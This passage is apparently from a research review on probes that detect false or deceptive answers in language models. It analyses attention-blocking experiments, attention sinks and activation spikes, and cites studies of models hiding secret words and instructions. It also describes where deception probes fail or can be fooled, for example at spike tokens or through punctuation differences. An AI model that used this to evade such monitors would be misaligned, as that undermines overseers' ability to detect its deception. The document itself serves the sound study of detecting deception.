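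Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, come closest to separating these explanations. They trained probes to detect false answers in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For a probe at layer $k$, they blocked attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question, in every layer from 1 to $k$. This flipped the probe's prediction for some questions and barely changed its output for others. Blocking random words of the question had much less effect. The results were similar whether the probe was applied to the token just before the answer word, the last token of the answer word, or the last token of the whole answer.

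Part of the contrast follows from the method, because Luo and colleagues sorted the questions into two groups by whether the verdict flipped. Two further experiments make the distinction more convincing. When they ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output changed substantially in the first group and little in the second. Replacing the key words with those of another question also changed far more verdicts in the first group.

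For the second group, the probe evidently relies on the answer itself, possibly on word cues or on an inference drawn within the answer. For the first group, the probe needs information from the question. But the block covers every layer up to the probe, so it cannot show whether that information arrived in early or late layers.

A test that separates all four explanations would block only the late layers. It could use the pairs of scenarios with identical answers, in a model with 32 layers:

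1. Train a probe for each answer position at layer 16 and at layer 24, and test it on new scenarios.
2. Run the model again, but let each answer token attend only to itself and the start marker in layers 17 to 24.
3. Probe each position at layer 24 again.

The table shows where the state should be readable at a given position under each explanation.

| Explanation | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 24, late attention blocked |
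|---|---|---|---|
| Early mixing | yes | yes | yes |
| Late mixing | no | yes | no |
| The token's own computation | no | yes | yes |
| Local word cues | no | no | no |

Word cues fail everywhere because both versions of the answer contain the same words. The third row assumes that early attention brought in the information needed to compute the state, but not the state itself. Real results would be a matter of degree, and different positions could match different rows.

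The result would be more trustworthy if answer tokens could not attend to one another in the blocked layers, since they could otherwise pass the state along. The experiment should also keep the start marker visible as a sink and set the blocked weights to zero after softmax, as in He and colleagues' experiments. A probe for something that needs no late attention, such as whether the word is a noun, would serve as a control. If that probe also failed, the block would probably have damaged the vectors in general.

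The result can also depend on whether the test keeps the original probe or trains a new one on the blocked model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a case in which both kinds of probe were perfect on held-out examples where the model was supposed to be truthful, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same deceptive examples. The test should report both results, because the original probe might miss a state that has only changed direction, and a new probe might find a substitute for the lost state.

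To test a probe for the truth of an answer, each pair of responses would have to differ in one decisive word and then continue identically. For example, one could begin "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the other "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with both continuing "and it lies in the south-east". The test would use only the tokens after the city's name. The dataset would also need statements in which "Sydney" is the right answer, because the probe could otherwise learn to detect the name instead of the error.

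### Sink tokens

A probe on the start marker can do no better than guessing, because the marker's vector is the same for every text. A full stop that has become a sink can still hold information about the preceding text. A probe's ability to find that information may depend on whether it reads the raw residual stream or the normalised version that the next block receives.

Suppose that a state moves a token's raw vector by 2 along the probe's direction $w$, which has length 1 and ignores the spike channels. A probe on raw vectors sees a shift of 2 at every token. With $d$ channels, normalisation changes the shift to

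$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h\rVert}\times 2$$

The table uses the Llama 2 7B example from earlier, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, and an assumed root mean square of 0.3 for an ordinary token's values. It leaves out the learned scaling factors.

| | Ordinary token | Token with the smaller spike | Token with the larger spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the raw vector | 19 | 933 | 3,044 |
| Shift seen by a raw probe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
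| Shift seen by a normalised probe | 6.7 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

A normalised probe trained on ordinary tokens would therefore almost certainly fail to detect the state at a sink. One trained only on sink tokens could still detect it by using much larger weights, because dividing by a nearly constant length destroys no information. But the model's next block applies the same weights to every token, so it cannot use larger ones only at sinks. If a raw probe succeeds at a sink and a normalised probe trained on ordinary tokens fails, the state is present but the model mostly cannot use it.

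None of the studies discussed here compares the two kinds of probe at the same sinks. The nearest evidence is from Torrielli and colleagues, who tested four models with secret words. In three of them, the position with the largest share of its energy in a few dominant channels was a spike token in every transcript, and the description of that position never revealed the word. This is more informative than the same result for lying, because fine-tuning could have led the model to encode the secret word even at the first token. It may also mean only that the describing model handles such unusual vectors badly.

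Except in such extreme cases, information could still be read from a concentrated vector. Across all positions, the secret word was more likely to be readable where the dominant channels held a larger share of the energy, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. Hidden instructions were less likely to be readable at those positions.

The findings about punctuation are compatible with the shrinking effect of a spike, because most punctuation in Llama 2 7B has no spike and can hold context at normal strength. Razzhigaev and colleagues' decoder could also use the layers before a spike forms.

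Spikes can also distort probes that average raw vectors. One value of 2,622 among 50 tokens adds about 52 to the average in that channel, where ordinary values are around 0.2. If every text contains the spike, the addition is nearly constant and need not affect the probe. If only texts with a full stop contain it, the average depends on punctuation, and when deceptive and honest answers differ in punctuation, a probe for deception could detect that difference instead. Leaving sink tokens out of the average avoids the problem.

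Layer 31 of Llama 2 7B cancels the spike, which gives a way to test this account. If the full stop has kept a state underneath the spike, a normalised probe trained on ordinary tokens should fail on the full stop from layer 2 to layer 30 and start to work at layer 31.
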